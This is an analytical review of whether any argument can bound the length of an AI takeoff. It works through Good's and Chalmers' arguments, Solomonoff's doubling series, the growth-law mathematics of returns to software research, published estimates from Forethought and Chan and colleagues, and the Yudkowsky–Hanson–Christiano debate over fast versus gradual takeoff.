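# Bounding arguments for fast AI takeoff: can anything show that an intelligence explosion must be extremely quick?

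## What would a bounding argument for fast takeoff have to show?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one. Guesses about its length range from minutes to decades, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they choose different starting and ending levels. A claim about the length of takeoff therefore means little unless both levels are stated.

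AI improves through hardware, meaning more and better computer chips, and through software, which in this literature covers everything else: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools that engineers build around a model. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new training method gets the same result from half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles even if the chips stay the same.

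AI is doing a growing share of the work to improve AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. This creates a feedback loop, since better AI can do better research, which produces better AI. Similar loops could run through chip design and chip manufacture, but those have to wait for factories. The main delay in the software loop is training a new leading model, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates takes about three months. Most of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while hardware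 stays fixed.

Many forecasters expect such a loop to make takeoff fast. A bounding argument would go further and show that takeoff cannot last longer than some stated short time, however it unfolds. "Bounding argument" is a descriptive phrase with no standard definition.

### Good's explosion and its missing rate

The idea of the loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In his 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

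Good's passage doesn't specify how long one machine needs to design the next, or how much better the next one is, so his word "unquestionably" doesn't establish speed. If each design took thirty years and brought a modest gain, all of Good's premises would still hold and human intelligence would still end up far behind, but the process would take centuries. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even the repetition, with each system building its successor, is only implicit in Good's text. Good's prediction that the first such machine would arrive by 2000 doesn't specify how quickly later machines would improve.

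In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast Good's reasoning as a formal argument that once there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will "soon after" be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He had to supply the timing separately. He stipulated that "soon after" means within decades, thought "within years" was not unreasonable, and remarked that some people would choose days. The argument has the same structure on all three readings, so it does not establish which is right.

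A related argument, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, does contain a rate. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are AIs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed would pass any finite level within four years.

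That has the form of a bound, but it depends entirely on the premise that two years of designers' work will always be enough for another doubling. As Chalmers says, the laws of physics prevent this from being true indefinitely. The four-year figure also can't be applied to Good's argument, because machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster, and vice versa. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the speed argument in 1996 but later stopped endorsing it. In 2013 he returned to Good's paragraph in a long study of what intelligence gains by working to improve itself, which ends by presenting the matter as an open problem.

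### Bounds, speed limits, forecasts and conditionals

An upper bound on duration is a claim that takeoff between two named levels cannot last more than, say, a year. This strong claim fails if even one realistic course of events takes two years.

A speed limit is the opposite bound, a claim that takeoff cannot be shorter than a stated time or progress faster than a stated rate. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute for training doubling every day or so instead of every three months. A trillionfold gain is about forty doublings, so under that limit it would take at least about forty days. No speed limit can show whether it would actually take forty days or forty years.

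Most published numbers are probability forecasts rather than bounds. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave about a 25% chance of takeoff in under a year and a 50% chance in under three years. Takeoff here meant going from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. When Davidson kept the same view of the world but defined both levels by tasks in AI research instead, the two chances fell to about 10% and 30%.

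Recent forecasts are bolder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. A reader can infer a short takeoff from these arrival dates, but the forecasts leave plenty of probability for a longer one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains one of the best-known cases for fast takeoff, but according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, even he concluded only that a fast or medium takeoff looks likely and that a slow one cannot be excluded.

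The remaining kind of claim is that takeoff is quick if some condition holds. Chan and colleagues offer a careful example, which depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all AI research, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Even if this calculation is correct, it doesn't bound the length of takeoff unless someone shows that both conditions hold, and both are still open questions.

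### A train with a minimum speed

If a train has at most 300 km left to travel and never drops below 100 km/h, it will arrive within three hours. You can know this without seeing the timetable or knowing the train's top speed.

The conclusion requires a minimum speed and a maximum distance, and both have to hold for the whole journey. A high typical speed is not enough. If the train covers 290 km at 200 km/h and then the last 10 km at 1 km/h, the trip takes more than eleven hours. The same arithmetic applies to takeoff. In Ord's treatment, the time to reach a given level is the sum of all the small gains along the way, each divided by the rate of progress at that point, so the slow stretches take up most of the time. In Solomonoff's series, for example, the first doubling takes two of the four years.

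For takeoff, the distance is the amount of improvement between the two levels, and the minimum speed is the slowest rate at which AI improves anywhere between them. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, which is a little over thirteen doublings. At one doubling every three months, which Forethought describes as the recent pace, that would take somewhat more than three years. To guarantee arrival within one year, effective compute would have to double at least every four weeks from start to finish. A bounding argument therefore needs more than a solid record of fast progress. It has to show that progress must accelerate to more than three times the recent pace and stay at least that fast throughout.

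The estimate of the distance is no more certain. Ten thousand was a best guess, but a bound needs a maximum. Some of Davidson's evidence suggests a shorter distance. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a comparable step for AI might take only ten times the training compute. Other evidence suggests a longer distance, because AI may be so much better at some tasks than at others that it can do the first fifth of them long before it can do the rest.

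Davidson came close to an upper bound in one place, with the claim that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to reach. Progress is already fast and will probably get faster, so if ten years are not enough, full automation must require an enormous amount of further progress. In Davidson's model, it was hard to produce a longer takeoff without assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task would take at least 10^38 arithmetic operations to train with 2020 algorithms. That is only a hundred times Davidson's median estimate of 10^36, so Davidson left about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than ten years.

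People could also choose to stop AI development. Chalmers handled this by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise, with disasters, disinclination and active prevention as the main examples. He also noted that if a defeater is anything that would prevent the outcome, the conclusion becomes nearly trivial. A bounding argument may reasonably set aside war or a deliberate pause, but not "any other bottleneck", because the conclusion would then be only that takeoff is quick unless something makes it slow.

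A constraint can force a quick takeoff only by ruling out every slow course. Constraints usually slow things down, as do the four that Chan and colleagues list for AI research: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as training runs that take time. But some constraints set a minimum speed. An aeroplane cannot stay up below a certain airspeed, so if it completes a flight of known length, it does so within a known time. The claim that self-improving AI must either fizzle or explode would similarly limit how long a completed takeoff could last, but it would not show that takeoff will be completed. A ceiling on how good software can get also helps the bound, by limiting how much improvement is possible, but only if the level of capability that marks the end of takeoff lies below that ceiling.

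### The two intervals

A takeoff can be naturally divided into two intervals at full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do all the work of AI researchers without humans. The first interval starts from partial automation, when AI can do a substantial share of that work, such as Davidson's 20%. On Anthropic's figures, this interval may already be under way. The second runs from full automation to AI far beyond human experts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a usable definition of that last level, which is that the AI's lead over the best humans on nearly every cognitive task is twice their lead over a median professional.

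A bound on the time to full automation of AI research doesn't bound the time from there to superintelligence, or vice versa. Before full automation, people still do some of the research, and their slowest tasks can hold up everything else. Full automation removes that particular bottleneck. Davidson gave only about a 10% chance that AI research would go from 20% to full automation in under a year, but guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would become superintelligent in less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. The second interval alone varies widely in the AI Futures Project's simulations. In some it lasts months, and in others the explosion dies out and AI needs more computing power before it can reach the final level.

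### Three tests for a candidate argument

A bounding argument needs premises that we can establish without assuming that takeoff will be fast. One of Bostrom's arguments doesn't meet this requirement. It describes an AI made of two subsystems, one of which improves rapidly but adds nothing to overall performance until it passes a threshold, when the whole system's performance jumps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that this assumes what it sets out to prove, namely that a critical subsystem could improve at enormous speed. The scenario can still illustrate how a fast takeoff might happen, but it would be useless as a premise in a bounding argument.

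The premises must also hold throughout the interval. Estimates of r come from past research, but a bound would need them to hold during and after the changes that takeoff brings. Chan and colleagues state that progress accelerates only while r stays above 1. Ord defends models of explosive growth by arguing that a model may fit well over a limited stretch and fail beyond it. That is a fair standard for a model, but for a bound the stretch has to include every point between the two levels.

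Finally, the bound must be months, not decades. Bostrom reserved the word "fast" for takeoffs of minutes, hours or days and called months or years "moderate", so it would be generous to call even a proven limit of one year "extremely quick". Davidson's ten years would be far too long, even without its exception. This test also conflicts with the other two, because the easiest way to make a minimum speed more defensible is to lower it, and halving the minimum doubles the time. If progress never fell below the recent pace, it would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap within a little over three years. A minimum of half that pace would be much easier to defend, but it would raise the limit to nearly seven years.

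## How do returns to software research translate into a limit on takeoff time?

In Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings, the first doubling takes D = 2 years, and the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it is q = ½. The total time therefore approaches a limit of D/(1 − q) = 2 ÷ ½ = 4 years. To get a similar limit for AI software, someone would have to find D and q for software research and show that q stays low enough for long enough.

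Later writers simplified Solomonoff's model into the neat series. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a pair of equations. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years with human computer scientists alone, and that its rate of decline is proportional to the total number of computer scientists, human and artificial. A constant yearly budget buys more artificial ones as computing gets cheaper. When there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time has dropped to two years.

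In these equations, the size of the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any budget above zero, but the date depends heavily on the budget. If one year's spending, at the starting price, buys as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones, this happens after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, but he still thought it very likely that the community could grow a hundredfold in about eleven years.

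Research usually gets harder as it goes on. Anyone modelling research now includes this, but his equations leave it out. In them, a community of a given size always cuts the price of computing at the same rate, however far computing has already advanced. A model of AI software has to allow for the increasing difficulty.

### The growth law

The usual way to allow for it comes from economics. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to a group of models in which a larger research effort means faster growth, because the record of the industrialised countries did not fit them. He proposed a modified version in which the long-run growth rate depends on such things as how fast the population grows. Its law for the production of ideas, applied to AI software, is:

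dS/dt = a L^λ S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, dS/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and a is a constant that captures how productive each researcher is. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to work with:

growth rate = a L^λ S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast if λ is 1 but only about one and a half times as fast if λ is 0.6. A λ below 1 reflects what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, in which people who work at the same time repeat each other's work and need coordinating.

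The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. For a research team of constant size, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 1, progress is half as fast after every doubling. If β is 0, improvements never get harder to find. Solomonoff's equations correspond to a β of 0 and a λ of 1.

As long as people do the research, better software does not produce more researchers. A team of constant size therefore needs 2^β times as long for each doubling as for the one before, and the only way to hold the pace steady is to keep hiring. The pace stays steady when L^λ grows exactly as fast as S^β, which means that each doubling of the workforce supports λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is r, the returns to software research:

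r = λ/β

Defining r in terms of cumulative research input is equivalent if the workforce grows at a steady rate, because the workforce and its cumulative work then double together. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same law and the same ratio. In Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r instead stands for 1 + λ − β. The two versions of r cross 1 at the same point, but their values are not otherwise interchangeable.

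### From the law to a sum

After full automation, AI supplies all the research labour, so L depends on S. If a company halves the compute needed to run its AI, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With hardware fixed, L = kS, where k is a constant.

Software can also improve by making each AI more capable instead of cheaper, but L = kS is less secure in this case. Chan and colleagues keep it by assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could overstate or understate the value of greater capability. For instance, they point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case gains in capability are worth more than the assumption implies.

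Putting kS in place of L in the growth law gives

growth rate = c S^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. Each doubling of software now has two effects on the pace of research. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes q times as long as the last one, where

q = 2^(β−λ)

If λ is larger than β, then r is above 1, q is below 1, and each doubling is quicker than the one before. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time. If β is larger, each doubling is slower than the one before.

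The total time for n doublings is D + Dq + Dq² + … , with n terms. Call this total T. Multiplying T by q shifts every term one place along, so when we subtract qT from T, everything cancels except the first term of one series and the last term of the other. That leaves T(1 − q) = D(1 − q^n), and so

T = D(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

When q is below 1, q^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and T approaches D/(1 − q) without exceeding it. This limit makes a bounding argument look possible. It doesn't depend on how far AI has to improve, so nobody has to decide how many doublings separate the first fully automated research from superintelligence. When q is exactly 1, the total is nD. When q is above 1, the formula still works, but the total grows without limit as n grows.

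The total time has a limit if each doubling time is shorter than the last by at least some fixed percentage. Falling doubling times alone don't guarantee a limit. For example, if successive doublings took D, D/2, D/3, D/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit. The bound therefore requires r to stay above 1 by at least some fixed margin.

### The seventeen-month calculation

Chan and colleagues use this sum to get their figure of a year and a half for a tenfold acceleration. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so q is 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or about 0.76. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of AI training. That is today's pace, so the calculation includes no initial speed-up from automation.

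Each doubling raises the growth rate by about 31%, and a tenfold increase takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is about 500 times as good as at the start, and the next doubling would take less than two weeks.

With the same numbers, the limit for any number of doublings is 4.5/0.24, or a little under 19 months. The first nine doublings take 17 months, and all later doublings, however many there are, take less than the remaining two. The length of an explosion in this model depends almost entirely on its early, slow part, because the time remaining at any moment is the current doubling time divided by 1 − q. When doublings have become ten times as fast, nine tenths of the limit has already passed.

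This helps because the late part is the least believable. Chan and colleagues say that such models break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also note that economists have checked the models against growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here. Stopping at nine doublings avoids the worst of the breakdown, but it doesn't address the lack of testing at high growth rates.

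The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort can only pull λ below 1, so Ord states the law with λ no higher than 1. The estimate of 1.40 comes from fields in which humans did the research, so Solomonoff's argument for expecting something like this from AI can't explain it. He argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine n times as large might be far more than n times as productive, because its parts can share everything they know in full detail, while human scientists mostly have to talk to each other.

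If we keep r at about 1.39 and lower λ to 1, β falls to 0.72, q rises to 0.82, and the limit goes from 19 months to about 26. That is still a short time, but the change shows that r alone does not determine how long takeoff lasts, because estimates with the same r can have different values of q.

### What happens as q approaches 1

The limit is very sensitive to q when q is close to 1, because the formula divides by 1 − q. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months when q is 0.9, 90 months (7.5 years) when q is 0.95, and 450 months (37.5 years) when q is 0.99.

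Small changes in the exponents can do this. If β stays at 1.01, q reaches 0.95 when λ falls from 1.40 to about 1.08, and about 0.99 when λ falls to 1.02. The corresponding values of r are 1.07 and 1.01, both explosive by the usual rule. Proving that r is above 1 would therefore show that the sum has a limit, but not whether that limit is one year or forty. A useful bound requires a minimum value for r, such as 1.2, and a figure for λ.

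### Why a short takeoff does not require r above 1

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the ratio in a more convenient form:

q = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of software progress doubles if parallel research labour suddenly doubles. In the simplest version of the law, p equals λ. Forethought also accounts for the computing power that experiments need, which stays constant in this scenario. Extra labour then speeds up only part of the research process, so p is λ multiplied by the share of progress that comes from labour, and r shrinks in the same proportion. Forethought's median guesses are 0.6 for λ and one half for labour's share, which gives p = 0.3. It uses a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for p.

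If p is low, progress accelerates slowly even when r is well above 1. Setting p to 0.3 in the seventeen-month calculation, while keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, raises q to 0.94 and the limit to about 80 months. The tenfold acceleration would then take six years instead of a year and a half.

Forethought nevertheless expects a fast takeoff, because it starts from a much faster pace. It takes the recent doubling time of software to be three months and its median initial speed-up is eightfold, so D is 3/8 of a month, or 0.375 months, which is about eleven days. Consider twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold improvement, which would take five years at the recent pace. If p is 0.3 and r stays constant, the time they take is:

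- about 5.5 months if r is 1.2, which is Forethought's median
- 7.5 months if r is 1
- about 9.4 months if r is 0.9

At r = 1.2 the sum has a limit of about eleven months, while at r = 1 and r = 0.9 it has no limit. In the model, the threshold determines whether the curve reaches infinity, but a takeoff of twenty doublings ends far short of that. All three takeoffs are over within ten months, and an observer who watched only the first few doublings would have trouble telling them apart.

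The starting speed has a stronger effect. Every term in the sum contains D, so, as Forethought notes, doubling the initial speed halves the length of the whole explosion. The table below gives the months needed for twenty doublings, again with p = 0.3, at the bottom, middle and top of Forethought's range for the initial speed-up.

| Initial speed-up | First doubling (months) | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
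|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 409 |
| 8 times | 0.375 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 102 |
| 32 times | 0.094 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 26 |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.9 crosses the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress and makes takeoff about 70% longer, while cutting the initial speed-up from eightfold to twofold makes it four times as long. A takeoff that starts 32 times as fast as today and slows throughout, at r = 0.9, finishes long before one that starts twice as fast as today and accelerates throughout, at r = 1.2.

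The same holds for the seventeen-month calculation, which assumes no initial speed-up. With an eightfold speed-up, the seventeen months would shrink to about two.

The value of r still matters. The last column shows that at r = 0.5 even an eightfold speed-up leaves a takeoff of more than eight years. Distance matters too. With the same speed-up but a hundred doublings instead of twenty, takeoff lasts about 11 months at r = 1.2, three years at r = 1 and twelve years at r = 0.9. But a bounding argument could still hold if r turned out to be slightly below 1, provided that research starts fast enough and does not have too far to go. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a related but more cautious point. Even if progress fizzles out and hardware is frozen, AI that can already do all AI research might still improve for a year or so about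 as fast as AI does now.

### The premises of a valid bound

So far we have assumed that r is constant, which nobody expects, but a bound doesn't require it. If r and p change from one doubling to the next, each doubling time is still the previous one multiplied by that step's q. If no q exceeds some maximum, the real takeoff can't take longer than one with the maximum q at every step. Putting worst-case values into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on takeoff time, as long as they really are the worst cases.

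The first of these concerns the starting speed. The bound needs a maximum for D, the time the first doubling takes once AI does all the research. If r never drops below 1, no later doubling takes longer than the first, so twenty doublings take at most 20D, whatever the value of p. For them to be guaranteed within a year, D must be at most 0.6 months. If software doubles every three months beforehand, that requires an initial speed-up of at least fivefold. Forethought's range starts at twofold, which guarantees only that the twenty doublings finish within two and a half years. The actual initial speed-up depends on how much automation adds to research, which the growth law does not determine.

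The bound also needs a minimum for r that holds throughout the interval. If r falls far below 1 for the first five doublings, it lengthens those doublings and every later one, since each doubling time depends on the one before. A lower minimum requires a faster start. With p at 0.3, guaranteeing twenty doublings in a year takes an initial speed-up of a little over six if r never falls below 0.9, and of nearly seventy if it might fall to 0.5. The worst case for p is a low value when r is above 1, because that weakens the acceleration, and a high value when r is below 1, because that strengthens the slowdown.

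In Forethought's own model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the effective limits of software. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between full automation and those limits. If the limits are forty doublings away, the first twenty doublings take about 7.6 months, compared with 5.5 if r stayed constant, and the thirty-first alone takes more than eight months. Forethought says this assumption about r could easily be very wrong in either direction, since returns might worsen much sooner or hold up until software is close to its limits.

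If r might be 1 or less, the bound also needs a maximum distance, because without one the sum can grow forever. The distance must be in the same units as the doubling time, which is easy to get wrong because sources define doublings differently. Chan and colleagues measure the first doubling by training efficiency. Forethought counts as a doubling any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. It estimates that software has been doubling every three months by that measure, while training efficiency has been doubling every six months. Twenty of Forethought's doublings would therefore correspond to about ten doublings of training efficiency, which is a thousandfold gain rather than a millionfold one.

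The limit D/(1 − q) also assumes that the doubling time can keep shrinking without reaching a minimum. If no doubling in the seventeen-month calculation could take less than a month, the first six would be unaffected, since each already takes longer than that, and they would take about 15 months in total. Each later doubling would take a month, so forty doublings, a trillionfold gain, would take 49 months instead of fewer than 19, and the total time would grow without limit as doublings were added. The total can still be bounded if both the minimum doubling time and a maximum number of doublings are known, because a minimum of m months adds at most n times m months over n doublings. Whether training and experiments impose such a minimum, and how low it is, are empirical questions.

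Finally, a fast takeoff requires that the people in charge not slow it down. Forethought's scenario excludes pauses to help humans understand what is happening, make development safe or assess legal risk. An ordinary pause lengthens takeoff only by its own duration. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. If governments enforced such a limit, it would have a larger effect than a pause because it would set a minimum time for each doubling.

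## Must self-improving AI either fizzle or explode?

A bound based on the doubling-time formula depends on measurements of r and the starting speed. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), part of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky proposed an argument that would make most of this measurement unnecessary. He thought that a self-improving AI would either stall or race far ahead of people, because a moderate pace would require opposing forces to balance almost perfectly. He called the range of conditions that would allow a moderate pace a "keyhole".

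### A process that feeds on itself

Suppose a bond pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the bond pays out $100 over ten years. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the interest earns interest and the total grows exponentially. Connecting a process's output to its input therefore changes the shape of the growth curve as well as its steepness.

Yudkowsky applied this to the history of intelligence. Natural selection, which worked in much the same way throughout, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Humans, whose brains have barely changed since, then expanded knowledge and technology exponentially or a little faster. An AI that redesigns its own thinking would differ from both, because each improvement would change the system that makes the next one. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process should peter out "or else go FOOM", meaning explode, and that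 anything in between would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

In the growth law, diminishing returns keep the doubling time constant only when β equals λ, which makes q equal to 1. Any difference between β and λ compounds with each doubling. After twenty doublings, the next one takes about 1% as long as the first if q is 0.8, and 87 times as long if q is 1.25.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons from each split atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He sketched three similar futures for AI: a fizzle with k below 1, a "combustion" with k just above 1, in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and an explosion with k far above 1. He expected any particular self-improving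 mind either to get stuck or to break through. Some minds on the border would make slow, steady progress, but he thought that this border "need not be wide" and that such minds would be moving towards the explosive side anyway.

### Support from evolution and from the size of the target

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that intelligence doesn't get much harder to improve. He reads the fossil record as showing that each further step from early hominids to modern humans did not take natural selection ten times as long, even though its methods never improved. Human intelligence also required a brain only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, rather than a hundred times.

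He also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a more efficient design could have saved a lot of energy by doing the same thinking with a smaller brain. If extra thinking had been worth little, brains should have shrunk as their design improved. They grew instead, which suggests that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable.

This is reasonable evidence against a barrier below human intelligence, but it is less informative about AI software beyond that level. John Maxwell points out in *Why AI may not foom* (2013) that evolution could also improve the brain's hardware, for example by adding neurons or packing them more densely, whereas an AI confined to its existing computers can improve only its software. Yudkowsky accepts that the brain-size evidence says very little about quantities. He relies on the lack of any known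 reason why improvements would become much harder just after the human level. But human research on AI does get harder. Chan and colleagues' average for β is 1.01, so with a constant number of researchers, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before.

The other support is the claim that people would call only a narrow range of speeds moderate. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky compared it to the range of temperatures in which people can live. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold, so it isn't bold to predict that a given place will be uninhabitable. He thought it similarly unremarkable to predict that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole".

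He later made a similar point about ability. In a passage collected on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he says that AI was roughly level with the best human Go players for only "a week in late January", before the program AlphaGo overtook them. This could mean that the gap between ordinary and exceptional human ability is small for AI. But it doesn't make a moderate rate of improvement less likely, and AlphaGo's developers were improving it at human speed.

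### Why "fizzle or explode" is not yet a bound

If the argument is sound, moderate speeds are very unlikely, which leaves a very fast or a very slow takeoff. A bounding argument still has to rule out the slow one.

Yudkowsky knew that self-improvement could fail. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer, can optimise itself once and become perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process gains nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and used them to make a few more improvements before it stalled. Yudkowsky's explanation was that both were far less capable than the people who built them. On his account, people keep improving AI until it can continue without them.

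Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that a particular AI might need centuries to become superintelligent. He replies that other projects would overtake it, and civilisation would keep trying new designs until one developed quickly. Continued attempts make a permanent fizzle less likely, provided that a fast design exists and people can find it, but the argument doesn't limit how long the search takes. If takeoff starts at full automation of AI research, any years spent on slow designs after that point are part of the takeoff.

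The fast case has no definite time limit either. In 2008 Yudkowsky took "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By 2013 he was saying that the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". *Hard Takeoff* ends by rejecting quantitative predictions, on the grounds that real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls that no model could anticipate.

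His reactor example shows why the threshold can't provide a time limit. In the first human-made chain reaction, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k but without relying on delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. As Maxwell objects, the comparison is little help in estimating how long an AI would take to improve itself.

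### The objections of 2008

Phil Goetz, who commented on the original posts, asked how Yudkowsky could call a moderate takeoff unlikely while denying that anyone could model takeoff mathematically. Goetz argued that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that modeling takeoff and judging a moderate one unlikely are different problems. In his analogy, predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is harder than estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth.

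That is a fair distinction, but astronomers can turn the size of the region into a probability because they know roughly how the asteroid is moving. For AI, the equivalent would be a probability distribution over q. Without one, we can't infer from the width of the keyhole how likely an AI is to pass through it. A better suggestion in the same comment thread is that a lower bound on the growth curve could be enough to show that an explosion is inevitable. That bound would be the minimum speed that a bounding argument requires, and Yudkowsky didn't provide one.

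Goetz also objected that AI starts out tied to the human timescale. People do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and even a very intelligent AI would depend on the human economy for a while, for instance to make its parts. This undermines the comparison with temperature, because AI research starts at the pace of human research and can only change from there, whereas we have no reason to expect a random place in the universe to be comfortable for people.

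Goetz also objected that the argument is convincing only if nothing acts to slow the process as it speeds up. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He accepted that bureaucracy slows human economies in this way, but attributed that to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI wouldn't remove the obstacle. An AI might, but then the argument depends on it being able to remove every such obstacle, which is a much stronger premise than the existence of a feedback loop.

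Maxwell calculated how fast an AI would improve if it started at the human pace. When an AI first becomes as capable as all the world's AI researchers together, it should make progress at the rate they do. Maxwell supposed that this would happen in 2080, after eighty years of research, and that the AI would then add one year's worth of research per year. Its software would improve by a little over 1% a year and take more than half a century to double. Growth would be exponential, because each improvement would speed up the next, but very slow.

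The figure is obsolete. Forethought estimates that software now doubles about every three months, so by the same reasoning the first doubling would take three months. But Maxwell was right that exponential growth can have any speed, and that the speed depends on the pace of research when the loop closes.

### Hanson's storms

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky on a different point, mainly doubting that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts, he describes sets of tools that people use to improve other tools in the same set. Such sets sometimes go through "storms" of rapid mutual improvement, but these usually end quickly. By his count, at most three storms in human history were long and influential enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

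His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that even if Engelbart had visited the future and seen modern software, it would have made little difference, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

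Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because better tools did not improve the team's brains. This difference makes Engelbart's project weaker evidence about AI that can do all the research itself. Hanson's history still shows that feedback loops can fade after a promising start, so a closed loop does not guarantee an explosion.

Yudkowsky quotes Hanson as predicting that the next great change in economic growth would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. This is much closer to a combustion than to an explosion in one laboratory, but even at one doubling a month, the economy would grow more than a thousandfold within a year. The steady exponential growth that the keyhole allows can therefore be extremely fast.

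### Christiano and the years before the explosion

The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so someone will build that version first, and it will already transform the world. He made the same argument about self-improvement. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

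Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

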